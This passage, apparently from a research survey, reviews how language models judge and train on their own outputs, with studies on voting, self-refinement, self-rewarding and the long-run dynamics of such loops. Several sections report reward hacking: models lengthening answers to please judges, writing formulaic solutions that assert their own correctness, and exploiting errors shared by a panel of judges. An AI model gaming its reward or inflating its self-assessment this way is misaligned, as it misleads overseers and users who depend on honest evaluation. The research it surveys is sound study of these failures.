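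The two methods also used very different amounts of computation. A single chain can't use 130 million tokens, which is hundreds of times the context window of MAI-Thinking-1. Singhi and colleagues left long chains out of their comparison partly because users can't control how much computation a model spends checking its own reasoning within one. Longer reasoning doesn't always help, either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models became less accurate when they reasoned beyond some length, and finds the same pattern when small models correct themselves.

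**Token-level confidence.** Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, describe DeepConf, which improves the vote without any judging calls. It uses the probabilities that the model computes while writing. The confidence at each token is

c = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)/k

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k likeliest next tokens. The value is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With three tokens at 98%, 1% and 1%, c is about 3.1, and with three nearly equal ones it is about 1.1. DeepConf averages c over stretches of text, for example the last 2,048 tokens, keeps the most confident answers, and takes a vote among them that gives more weight to higher confidence.

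The table shows accuracy with 512 answers per problem, when DeepConf kept the top 10% by confidence at the end of the reasoning:

| Model | Test | One answer | Plain vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
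| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The last row shows a loss from keeping so few answers. GPT-OSS-120B was confident in some of its mistakes, and removing the less confident answers also removed some correct ones. Keeping the top 90% avoided the loss but brought no gain.

DeepConf can also save computation. After generating 16 complete answers, it sets a confidence threshold and stops any new chain that falls below it. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than the plain vote and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the vote. This version scores a chain by its least confident stretch, and a longer chain has more stretches in which confidence could drop. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines whether the confidence signal mainly measures length.

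Simpler confidence measures do less well. In *Inverse Reasoning Models*, choosing the answer with the highest log-probability was right 63.1% of the time on the 472 GSM8K problems, compared with 75.4% for the vote. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the two methods were about equally accurate.

For questions with a short final answer, then, voting and DeepConf are hard to beat on a limited budget. Neither works for short stories.

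### Selecting or revising

A model can criticise an answer and rewrite it instead of choosing among finished answers. The new version can be better than every earlier one, which is impossible with selection alone, but it can also be worse.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had the same model write an answer, give specific feedback on it, and revise it, for up to four rounds. All earlier versions and feedback stayed in the prompt. GPT-4 improved on all seven tasks. It made 36.0% of programs faster, up from 27.3%, and worked 45% of the required concepts into a sentence, up from 15%. In mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to poor judgment, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5 points.

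Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that revision without outside feedback made reasoning worse. They asked each model to answer, review its answer, and answer again:

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
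| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Earlier papers reported gains on the same tests because they used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K with this method because it never revised a correct answer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also disputed Self-Refine's success at writing sentences that include required concepts. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. With a better original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1%. In another test, copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses in total, this debate scored 83.0%, while a plain vote over the same number of responses scored 88.2%.

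Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on GSM8K, yes-or-no reading questions and questions about causes. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on the reading questions. The change in accuracy is

(1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length, repaired 48.1% of its wrong GSM8K answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, and gained 6.5 points. At the same rates, a model that was already right 95% of the time would lose 1.6 points. The better a model is, the more careful its revisions have to be.

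This helps explain why training to reason at length hasn't settled the dispute. Models trained this way can correct many mistakes, but they also have more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Two others in the test gained 7.3 and 11.2 points on the questions about causes. One of these, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, corrected 27 answers on GSM8K but changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. About half of its first attempts there had hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of what it does when it can finish its reasoning.

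Deciding when to revise can matter more than the revision. On the reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%. Accuracy reached 86.0% when a small separate program used the first answer to decide whether to revise it. The program was trained on questions with known answers. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

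## Does training on self-rated outputs make a model better?

Training a model on its own highly rated answers is meant to give the benefit of best-of-N from a single answer, without generating and rating extra ones for every prompt.

### Two recipes

One recipe fine-tunes the model on the answers that pass the filter:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. The judge rates every answer, and the filter discards those below a pass mark.
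3. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to the kept answers.
4. The new model writes the next set of answers, and the cycle repeats.

In step 3, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) × log p_new(y | x)

over the sampled answers, where r is 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, show that this cycle is a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting samples and fitting a model to them. The distribution that the model is fitting is the filtered distribution from Bayes' rule. Training therefore aims at what the filter already achieves, and the benefit is that the model no longer needs the filter.

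A second round filters answers from the improved model. If the judge's pass rates stay the same and training matches its target exactly, the share of good answers in the earlier worked example rises from 20% to 41% after one round, 54% after two and 57% after three. It falls to 55% in the fourth round because the plainly bad answers are almost gone by then, and the judge passes plausible wrong answers slightly more often than good ones.

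The other recipe trains on pairs:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge rates them.
2. A program pairs the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one, and drops the prompt if their ratings are equal.
3. Training raises the probability of the winner relative to that of the loser.

A common method for step 3 is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−ln σ(β × [ln(p_new(w)/p(w)) − ln(p_new(l)/p(l))])

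Here w is the winner, l is the loser, p is the model before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The formula comes from exponential reweighting, where a rating equals β ln(p*/p) + β ln Z. The β ln Z term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference between their ratings. The expression inside σ is the rating difference that the trained model's probabilities imply, and training increases it.

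Before training, both logarithms are zero and σ is 0.5. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses β = 0.1. To bring σ to 0.9 at that setting, the winner's probability has to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, relative to the loser's. If each answer has 500 tokens, this requires raising the probability of each token in the winner by only about 2% and lowering that of each token in the loser by about the same amount.

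Training on pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated answers only requires the judge to rank answers to the same prompt, so uniformly generous ratings do no harm. Pairs also include examples of what to avoid. Yuan and colleagues found that adding only highly rated answers to the training data did not help, while adding pairs did. But the model learns whatever separates the higher-rated answers from the lower-rated ones, so if the judge prefers longer answers, the model learns to write longer ones.

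### Filtering with known answers

Both recipes work with any source of ratings. Filtering with known answers shows how well fine-tuning on the kept answers can work when the filter makes few mistakes. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR, 2022) has the model write one solution to each problem and keeps the solutions with the right final answer. When the final answer is wrong, STaR adds the correct one to the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that adding the correct answer to the prompt produced many more solutions with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning.

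ReST-EM samples many solutions to each problem. The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, with 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems. Each round fine-tunes the original model on the latest solutions. This did about as well on the task itself as fine-tuning the previous round's model, and it carried over much better to other tasks.

The models gained more from their own correct solutions than from solutions written by people. They also did better in majority votes and when they had several attempts at a problem, avoiding the decline that Song and colleagues saw in their self-judging loop. In the worked example, a filter that checked against known answers would keep only the 20 good answers, so the training target would be 100% good after one round instead of 41%.

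Even so, ReST-EM's gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models were overfitting, meaning they learned the particular training problems too closely. So when a self-judging loop stalls after two or three rounds, the judge may not be the only cause.

### Majority answers and written principles

Without known answers, a developer can use agreement as the filter. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, had a model with 540 billion parameters answer unlabelled questions several times with written reasoning, and took the majority answer as the label. They then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions. They tested it on GSM8K, on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and on ANLI-A3, which asks whether one statement follows from another:

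| Test | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 82.1% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA | 90.0% | 94.4% | 44% |
| ANLI-A3 | 63.4% | 67.9% | 12% |

These gains were measured against ground truth, although the training used no known answers. The GSM8K score before training matches PaLM-540B's score with a majority vote over 40 samples, so the comparison is probably between votes before and after training. If so, the model did more than learn to give its majority answer on a single try.

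Training removed a larger share of errors on the tests where the model was already more accurate. This may be because the majority answer is a better training label where the model is usually right, though three tests are too few to establish a pattern. Huang, Gu and colleagues also found that training on varied lines of reasoning was critical to the result. The model didn't state ratings of its outputs in this work, and a majority vote can't select the best of several short stories.

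In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model states its judgments of answers against a list of written principles, then criticises and revises the answers. According to Yuan and colleagues, the resulting data trains a separate reward model, a program that scores answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well. The reward model stays frozen while the language model changes. People wrote the principles, so part of the standard comes from outside the model. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison in which training on AI feedback did about as well as training on human feedback.

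### A model that rewards itself

Yuan and colleagues used the model they were training as its own judge, so the judge changed along with the model. They started with Llama 2 70B straight from pre-training and trained it on 3,200 requests with good human answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers.

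The volunteers had ranked answers without explaining their rankings or giving scores out of 5, so the researchers used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the human answers to write explanations and scores for the judging examples. They kept those that put the answers in the same order as the volunteers had, so the judge learned its standard from human rankings.

In each self-rated round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and rated every answer three times. The judging prompt awarded up to five points, one at a time, for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. The researchers averaged the three ratings, paired the best answer with the worst, and trained with DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Although Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, the first one trains only on the examples from Open Assistant:

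| Measure | Open Assistant examples only | One self-rated round | Two self-rated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

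The model improved a great deal by the first measure, but its answers also became 2.3 times as long, and language-model judges often rate longer answers higher. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later versions. So the gain isn't only a result of how GPT-4 rates answers, although the raters were the researchers themselves and people can also prefer longer answers.

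However, the model did not improve on tests with known answers. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 3.6 points on Natural Questions, and stayed level on MMLU. Yuan and colleagues suggest that requests like those in Open Assistant have little to do with these tests. They also found little improvement on mathematical and logical requests in the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, and concluded that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has, which resembles Gwern's account of the French translations.

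The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points over the two self-rated rounds, although these contained no new examples of judging. Earlier training on judging examples based on human rankings had helped much more, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more. Before the model had seen any judging examples, a prompt that described the five scores as multiple-choice options gave only 26.6% agreement, instead of 65.1%.

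Although the model rated its own answers, the experiment also relied on other models. A chat version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 judged successive versions of the model against each other during training to help the researchers decide when to stop.

Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 extension of this method, also trains the model's ability to judge. In each round, the model rates its answers, compares those ratings with one another, and trains on pairs of better and worse ratings as well as pairs of answers. However, the model's own comparisons still determine which ratings count as better.

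### Kimi K2

More recently, developers have combined self-judging with other sources of feedback, and the term "self-improvement" has widened accordingly. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to methods that use teacher models, separate judges or automated tests, as long as the loop needs no continuous human supervision.

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-judging in reinforcement learning to train its model K2. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, the reward comes from that check. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares its own answers in pairs, and the reward depends on how they rank.

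For each prompt, K2 writes several answers, and training minimises the average of

(r − r̄ − τ × log(p_new(y | x)/p_old(y | x)))²

where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, and τ controls how far the model moves. The expression is zero when log(p_new/p_old) = (r − r̄)/τ. This is the exponential reweighting again, with τ in place of β.

Moonshot used outside data to train the judge in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learned to judge from preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it kept training as a judge on its own attempts at tasks with checkable results. The second step is meant to help the judge keep up as the answers improve, and it depends on practice with mathematics and code also improving how K2 judges stories and advice.

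The judge follows written criteria for clarity, conversation and objectivity, along with criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of request. Two more rules are meant to prevent reward hacking, which is raising the reward without improving quality. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. Training also cuts off and penalises answers that exceed a length limit for their type of task, which counters one of the tendencies seen in Llama 2.

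The K2 report acknowledges that the criteria may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single, definite recommendation. A higher self-rating could then come with worse calibration.

K2 won 85% of its creative writing comparisons in Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended prompts, where a language model judged the answers. People also liked its answers. In July 2025, it ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard where users vote without knowing which model wrote which answer. But both results reflect K2's entire training, so they don't show how much self-judging contributed.

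### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs are harder to judge than numerical answers. A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to judge proofs before training it to write them.

They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a mostly sound one 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The judge then trained to write a list of flaws and a score, with a reward of

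1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

A judge can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while listing flaws that don't exist. To prevent this, the experts also scored the judge's written analyses, and a second judge learned from those scores to check whether the listed flaws were real. Adding the second judge's verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the second judge, without making the first judge's scores less accurate.

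The model that wrote proofs had the weakness that a self-judging loop would suffer from. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the trained judge easily found flaws. They changed this by rewarding the assessment as well as the proof. If the response has the required format, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

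where s is the trained judge's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave itself, and m is the quality of the writer's analysis. Suppose the proof is worthless, so s = 0. A writer that claims a perfect score gets nothing, while one that admits the failure and explains it well gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, and a correct proof that its writer rates 0.5 gets at most 0.88. The writer does best if it finds and repairs the flaws before it finishes.

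As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for the judge to find, so it needed new labelled examples. To produce the labels, Shao and colleagues had the judge analyse each proof many times and used further calls to the model to check the flaws it reported. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and the analyses err independently, at least one of 16 will find it 97% of the time. The procedure would still miss any flaw that the judge never recognises. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced the human experts entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

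The final model wrote and checked proofs. In the mode that used the most compute, it started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to fix the flaws it had found, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the proofs it had rated highest. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

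On the problems the model solved fully, its proofs passed all 64 of its own checks, and on the others it typically identified real flaws in its work. The judges in earlier sections were rarely close to this accurate. This result is evidence that a model can learn to judge its own proofs reliably, but the training began with expert scores for both proofs and analyses. The competition results also reflect both better training and a very large search, so we can't tell from them how much self-judging improved a single proof.

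Shao and colleagues scored their other results with the final version of their own judge. When the model made up to eight successive attempts at problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, its average score rose substantially, and the proofs it rated highest among 32 scored much better than the average. They had trained the proof-writing model to score well with earlier versions of that judge, so some of the gain could come from agreement between two closely related models rather than better proofs.

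### Learning to judge as part of training

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery and technology company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter model that practises judging its own attempts whenever its progress in reinforcement learning slows. The practice concentrates on hard cases, and the quality of the attempt affects how much each judgment counts. Meituan's LongCat team observed that even advanced reasoning models struggle to tell whether their own attempts are correct without ground truth. The team credits the judging practice with faster learning and better answers, but this general claim doesn't separate its effects from those of several other techniques used in training.

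Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training models to judge their own solutions in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with known answers. In ordinary training, the model received a reward of 1 for solving a problem. In judging practice, it saw a problem with one of its own solutions and was rewarded for correctly identifying the solution as right or wrong. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

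The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Solving and judging in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Alternating phases of solving and judging | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Removing the judging phases from the alternating version lowers accuracy by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. The gains vary by test. On the small AMC set, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 points lower with alternating training than with solving alone. Judging brought no consistent benefit when the model practised both solving and judging in every step.

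Models trained only to judge solutions could, surprisingly, solve about as many problems as models trained to solve them, probably because checking a solution involves much of the same mathematics as finding one. The judging models also wrote much shorter solutions, with the largest using about a quarter as many tokens, so their accuracy can't come from longer answers.

Training to solve problems did not reliably improve judging. The 3-billion-parameter model judged a different model's solutions correctly 59.8% of the time before training, 55.2% after training to solve, and 65.7% after training to judge. This is a problem for a loop that trains a model only on its best answers and relies on its judging to improve as well. Llama 2's judging did improve slightly without being trained to judge, but it was ranking ordinary chat answers.

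Chen, Wang and colleagues show that learning to judge can make a model better at mathematics, as measured against ground truth, without making its outputs longer. Known answers determined every reward, including the rewards for judging, so the results don't show that a model can improve from its own opinion of its answers. They tested only small models on mathematics, so it's unclear whether the effect would hold for larger models or other subjects.

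A comparison from October 2026 comes closer to the original proposal. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters breaks tasks into parts, writes a list of criteria for each part, and scores its own work against them. The scores serve as rewards in training. The researchers replaced the model with Kimi, a much stronger outside model, in one or both of the judging roles:

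| Who writes the criteria | Who scores the work | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | 72.3% |
| Kimi | The model itself | 71.4% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.1% |
| The model itself, after training on verified outcomes | The model itself | 74.8% |

Without special training, the small model's own ratings were about as useful as Kimi's, since the difference of 0.8 points is within the variation between training runs. Training the small model to write better criteria added 2.6 points and put it slightly ahead of Kimi. This training used verified outcomes, which are available for tasks of this kind but not for short stories.

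## What happens when the loop runs for a long time?

The worked example can continue for many rounds. Suppose the judge still passes 80% of good answers, 90% of plausible wrong ones and 20% of plainly bad ones, and each round of training matches its target exactly:

| Rounds completed | Good | Wrong but plausible | Plainly bad | New answers the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 39% |
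| 1 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 61% |
| 2 | 54% | 34% | 12% | 76% |
| 3 | 57% | 40% | 3% | 82% |
| 4 | 55% | 44% | 1% | 84% |
| 5 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 85% |
| 10 | 38% | 62% | 0% | 86% |

A user who has no known answers to check against can see only the last column, which rises in every round. By the sixth round, plausible wrong answers outnumber good ones. After 20 rounds, only 16% of the answers are good, but the judge passes 88% of all answers.

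After k rounds, each type's share is proportional to its original share times its pass rate to the power k. In the long run, the type with the highest pass rate makes up almost all of the answers, even if it was rare at the start. Suppose one answer in a million is worthless text that the judge always passes. After about 110 rounds, it would be the most common type of answer.

The table assumes that each verdict is a fresh random draw. If the judge instead always gives the same text the same verdict, every story that passes the first round also passes an identical second round, and the share of good stories stays at 41%. Further gains then need either a stricter filter, such as a pass mark of 9 instead of 8, or generalisation, where training on the kept stories also improves stories unlike them. Generalisation can also spread the judge's mistakes to those other stories.

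### Why the gains shrink

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, show that two factors determine how much a model gains by choosing between two of its own answers:

gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two random answers to the same prompt. The judge's skill, ν, is the probability that it picks the better answer, minus 1/2, averaged so that pairs with a larger difference count more. If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

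A loop can therefore stall because the answers no longer differ in quality (μ is zero) or because the judge can't distinguish better answers from worse ones (ν is zero). If ν becomes negative, the judge prefers worse answers on average. Motwani and colleagues also prove that a small enough training step on pairwise verdicts changes average quality in proportion to the gap, so a negative gap makes the model worse.

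In the worked example, ν becomes negative. If a coin toss decides between two answers with the same verdict, the judge ranks a good answer above a plainly bad one 80% of the time, but above a plausible wrong one only 45% of the time. Most comparisons at first involve a plainly bad answer, but after three rounds nearly all the remaining ones involve a plausible wrong one.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how fast the gains shrink. They compare a single answer with one that the model selects from several, by discarding those with low self-ratings and keeping the likeliest of the rest. For each, they measure the uncertainty, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Training lowers the uncertainty of single answers at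 a rate α × E and that of selected answers at a slower rate β × E, where E grows roughly linearly with the gap G between them. It follows that

G(t) ≈ G∞ + (G₀ − G∞) × e^(−ct)

where G₀ is the gap at the start, G∞ is the gap that remains at the end, and c is a constant proportional to α − β. Every round closes the same fraction of what is left, so most of the improvement comes early. If the gap closes completely, the uncertainty of single answers falls by G₀ × α/(α − β) in total. That equals the original gap if selection doesn't improve during training (β = 0), and twice the gap if selection improves half as fast as single answers do.

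Sun and colleagues found that this curve fits several models well on mathematics problems. It also agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that the gap almost closes on GSM8K within two or three rounds. But uncertainty doesn't measure correctness, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer counts as highly capable here. The equations also assume that both kinds of answer keep improving, so the curve can flatten but never fall, although accuracy often fell in longer experiments.

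### A model that asks itself "Is the answer correct?"

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) did nearly what ryan_greenblatt had proposed in 2021. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters straight from pre-training, wrote six solutions to each GSM8K problem. The same model then read the problem, each solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Training made a solution more likely if its reward was above the average of the six.

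The judge was live, meaning it was always the current version of the model, and it had no special training in judging. The method, which Rentschler and Roberts call RLME, used no known answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run. Across six runs, accuracy stayed close to that of a model rewarded for matching the known answers.

Some of this rise may come from the model learning to format its answers rather than getting better at mathematics. The program counted only final answers that the model put in a particular kind of box, which a model straight from pre-training may often fail to do. Rentschler and Roberts don't report how many of the early failures had this cause.

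They also varied which model wrote the solutions and which judged them. When a frozen Qwen3-4B-Base was the judge, accuracy depended heavily on which of five models wrote the solutions. The choice of judge mattered less when Qwen3-4B-Base was the writer. They consider this consistent with judging being easier than writing solutions, but it would also fit if most of the gain came from abilities the writer already had.

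When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's response to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

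A panel of judges didn't prevent the collapse. The reward was the average of the scores from the live model and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. It rose more smoothly, but the writer again learned to produce wrong solutions that most of the judges approved. Averaging doesn't remove the errors that the judges share, and with long training the writer learns to exploit them.

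Including a small number of known answers worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in some of the judging prompts before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy remained stable with known answers in 10% of the prompts and fell only slightly with 1%. They suggest that these cases anchor the judge's notion of correctness, but they don't test this explanation. The result comes from one model and one set of problems, so 1% may not be enough for other models or problems.

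The same method can reward other qualities. Also asking the model whether a solution was between 200 and 500 characters long nearly halved the length of solutions without a significant loss of accuracy. The judging prompt included the measured length, so the model didn't have to count characters.

In another experiment, the training prompts included the right answer, and the test prompts included a random wrong one. A model trained with known answers learned to justify whichever answer the prompt contained, and so did a model trained with a judge that was asked "Is the answer correct?" Rentschler and Roberts then asked the judge whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. The model trained with that question reached over 80% accuracy despite the wrong answers in the test prompts. Training with known answers can therefore still lead to reward hacking,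 and a judge that reads the reasoning can sometimes reward qualities that a check of the final answer misses.

They also combined the two kinds of reward on reading questions. One part of the reward depended on whether the model's answer matched the known answer, and the other on whether the model itself judged that the text supported its answer. On FaithEval, which uses texts that contradict common knowledge, accuracy was 28.2% before training, 61.8% with known answers only and 70.4% with both. On questions from the same sources as the training data, accuracy was 57.0% with both, compared with 62.1% with known answers only. More than half of that difference comes from DROP, one of the eight sources, where accuracy was 24.2% with both and 50.7% with known answers only.

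### Do the ratings cause the early gains?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the reward contains no information. The best-known example comes from a 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, the paper's main result was that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on known answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

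Researchers disagree about the reason, and the review describes three explanations. One concerns clipping, a common rule in reinforcement learning that limits how far a single update can change a probability. With random rewards, clipping may favour outputs that are already likely. For Qwen, these usually involve reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

The test problems may also have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them and Llama-3.1-8B 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the Qwen2.5-Math technical report also acknowledges possible contamination.

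The remaining explanation is that stronger models benefit more, regardless of model family. Its supporters argue that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and report gains in models other than Qwen. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so the review treats the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. In one experiment, it trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts of random tokens. The model's accuracy afterwards differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before those tokens. The paper interprets this to mean that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, and that even random updates sometimes reinforce it. This explanation resembles Gwern's account of the French translations.

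Any experiment on self-ratings therefore needs a control run that uses the same model, prompts and number of steps but shuffles the ratings among the answers to each prompt. If self-ratings raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25 points and shuffled ratings raised it by 21, the ratings themselves would account for only 4 points. The experiment should also include a model from another family and a test newer than the models.

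Rentschler and Roberts did not report such a run. Their main results come from a Qwen model and from GSM8K, which is older than the model, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 30% to 90% the ratings caused. The later collapse is better evidence that the ratings had an effect. The writer learned to write in ways that raised the judge's ratings, and it could not have raised a random reward that way.

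### When agreement is the reward

Experiments that reward a model for agreement among its own answers, rather than using its stated ratings, show a similar rise and fall. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. They trained the model on three sets of math problems and tested it on others.

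Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. With two of the three training sets, it matched the result of training on known answers. With the hardest, DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of what training on known answers achieved. The same model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, so not all of the doubling is evidence that agreement is useful.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward suddenly jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes a reward for agreement, because identical answers always agree.

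Even without this shortcut, rewarding agreement can improve a model only up to a limit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for matching the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. At best, the model ends up correctly answering only the questions on which its initial majority answer was right.

Other models and rewards fail in similar ways. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), all three self-rewarding methods used for comparison collapsed on two sets of mathematics problems. One model, trained to give answers that agreed across its attempts, worked through a problem correctly and then answered "0" because its other attempts did the same. Another, trained to be confident, repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit.

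*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares a reward for agreement with one for confidence across several models and subjects. Under long training, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, stayed stable, and only with the reward for agreement. With the reward for confidence, it collapsed after about 200 steps.

### Loss of diversity

Each round of training removes some of the differences between answers that a filter needs. If training measures the KL penalty from the previous round's model and the ratings r stay the same, T rounds of exponential reweighting give a distribution proportional to

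p(y | x) × exp(T × r(x, y)/β)

If each round measures the penalty from the previous round's model, ten rounds with a strong penalty (β = 10) have the same effect as one round with a weaker penalty (β = 1). With more rounds, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-rated texts. Measuring the penalty from the original model prevents this, because the target then stays the same however long training lasts.

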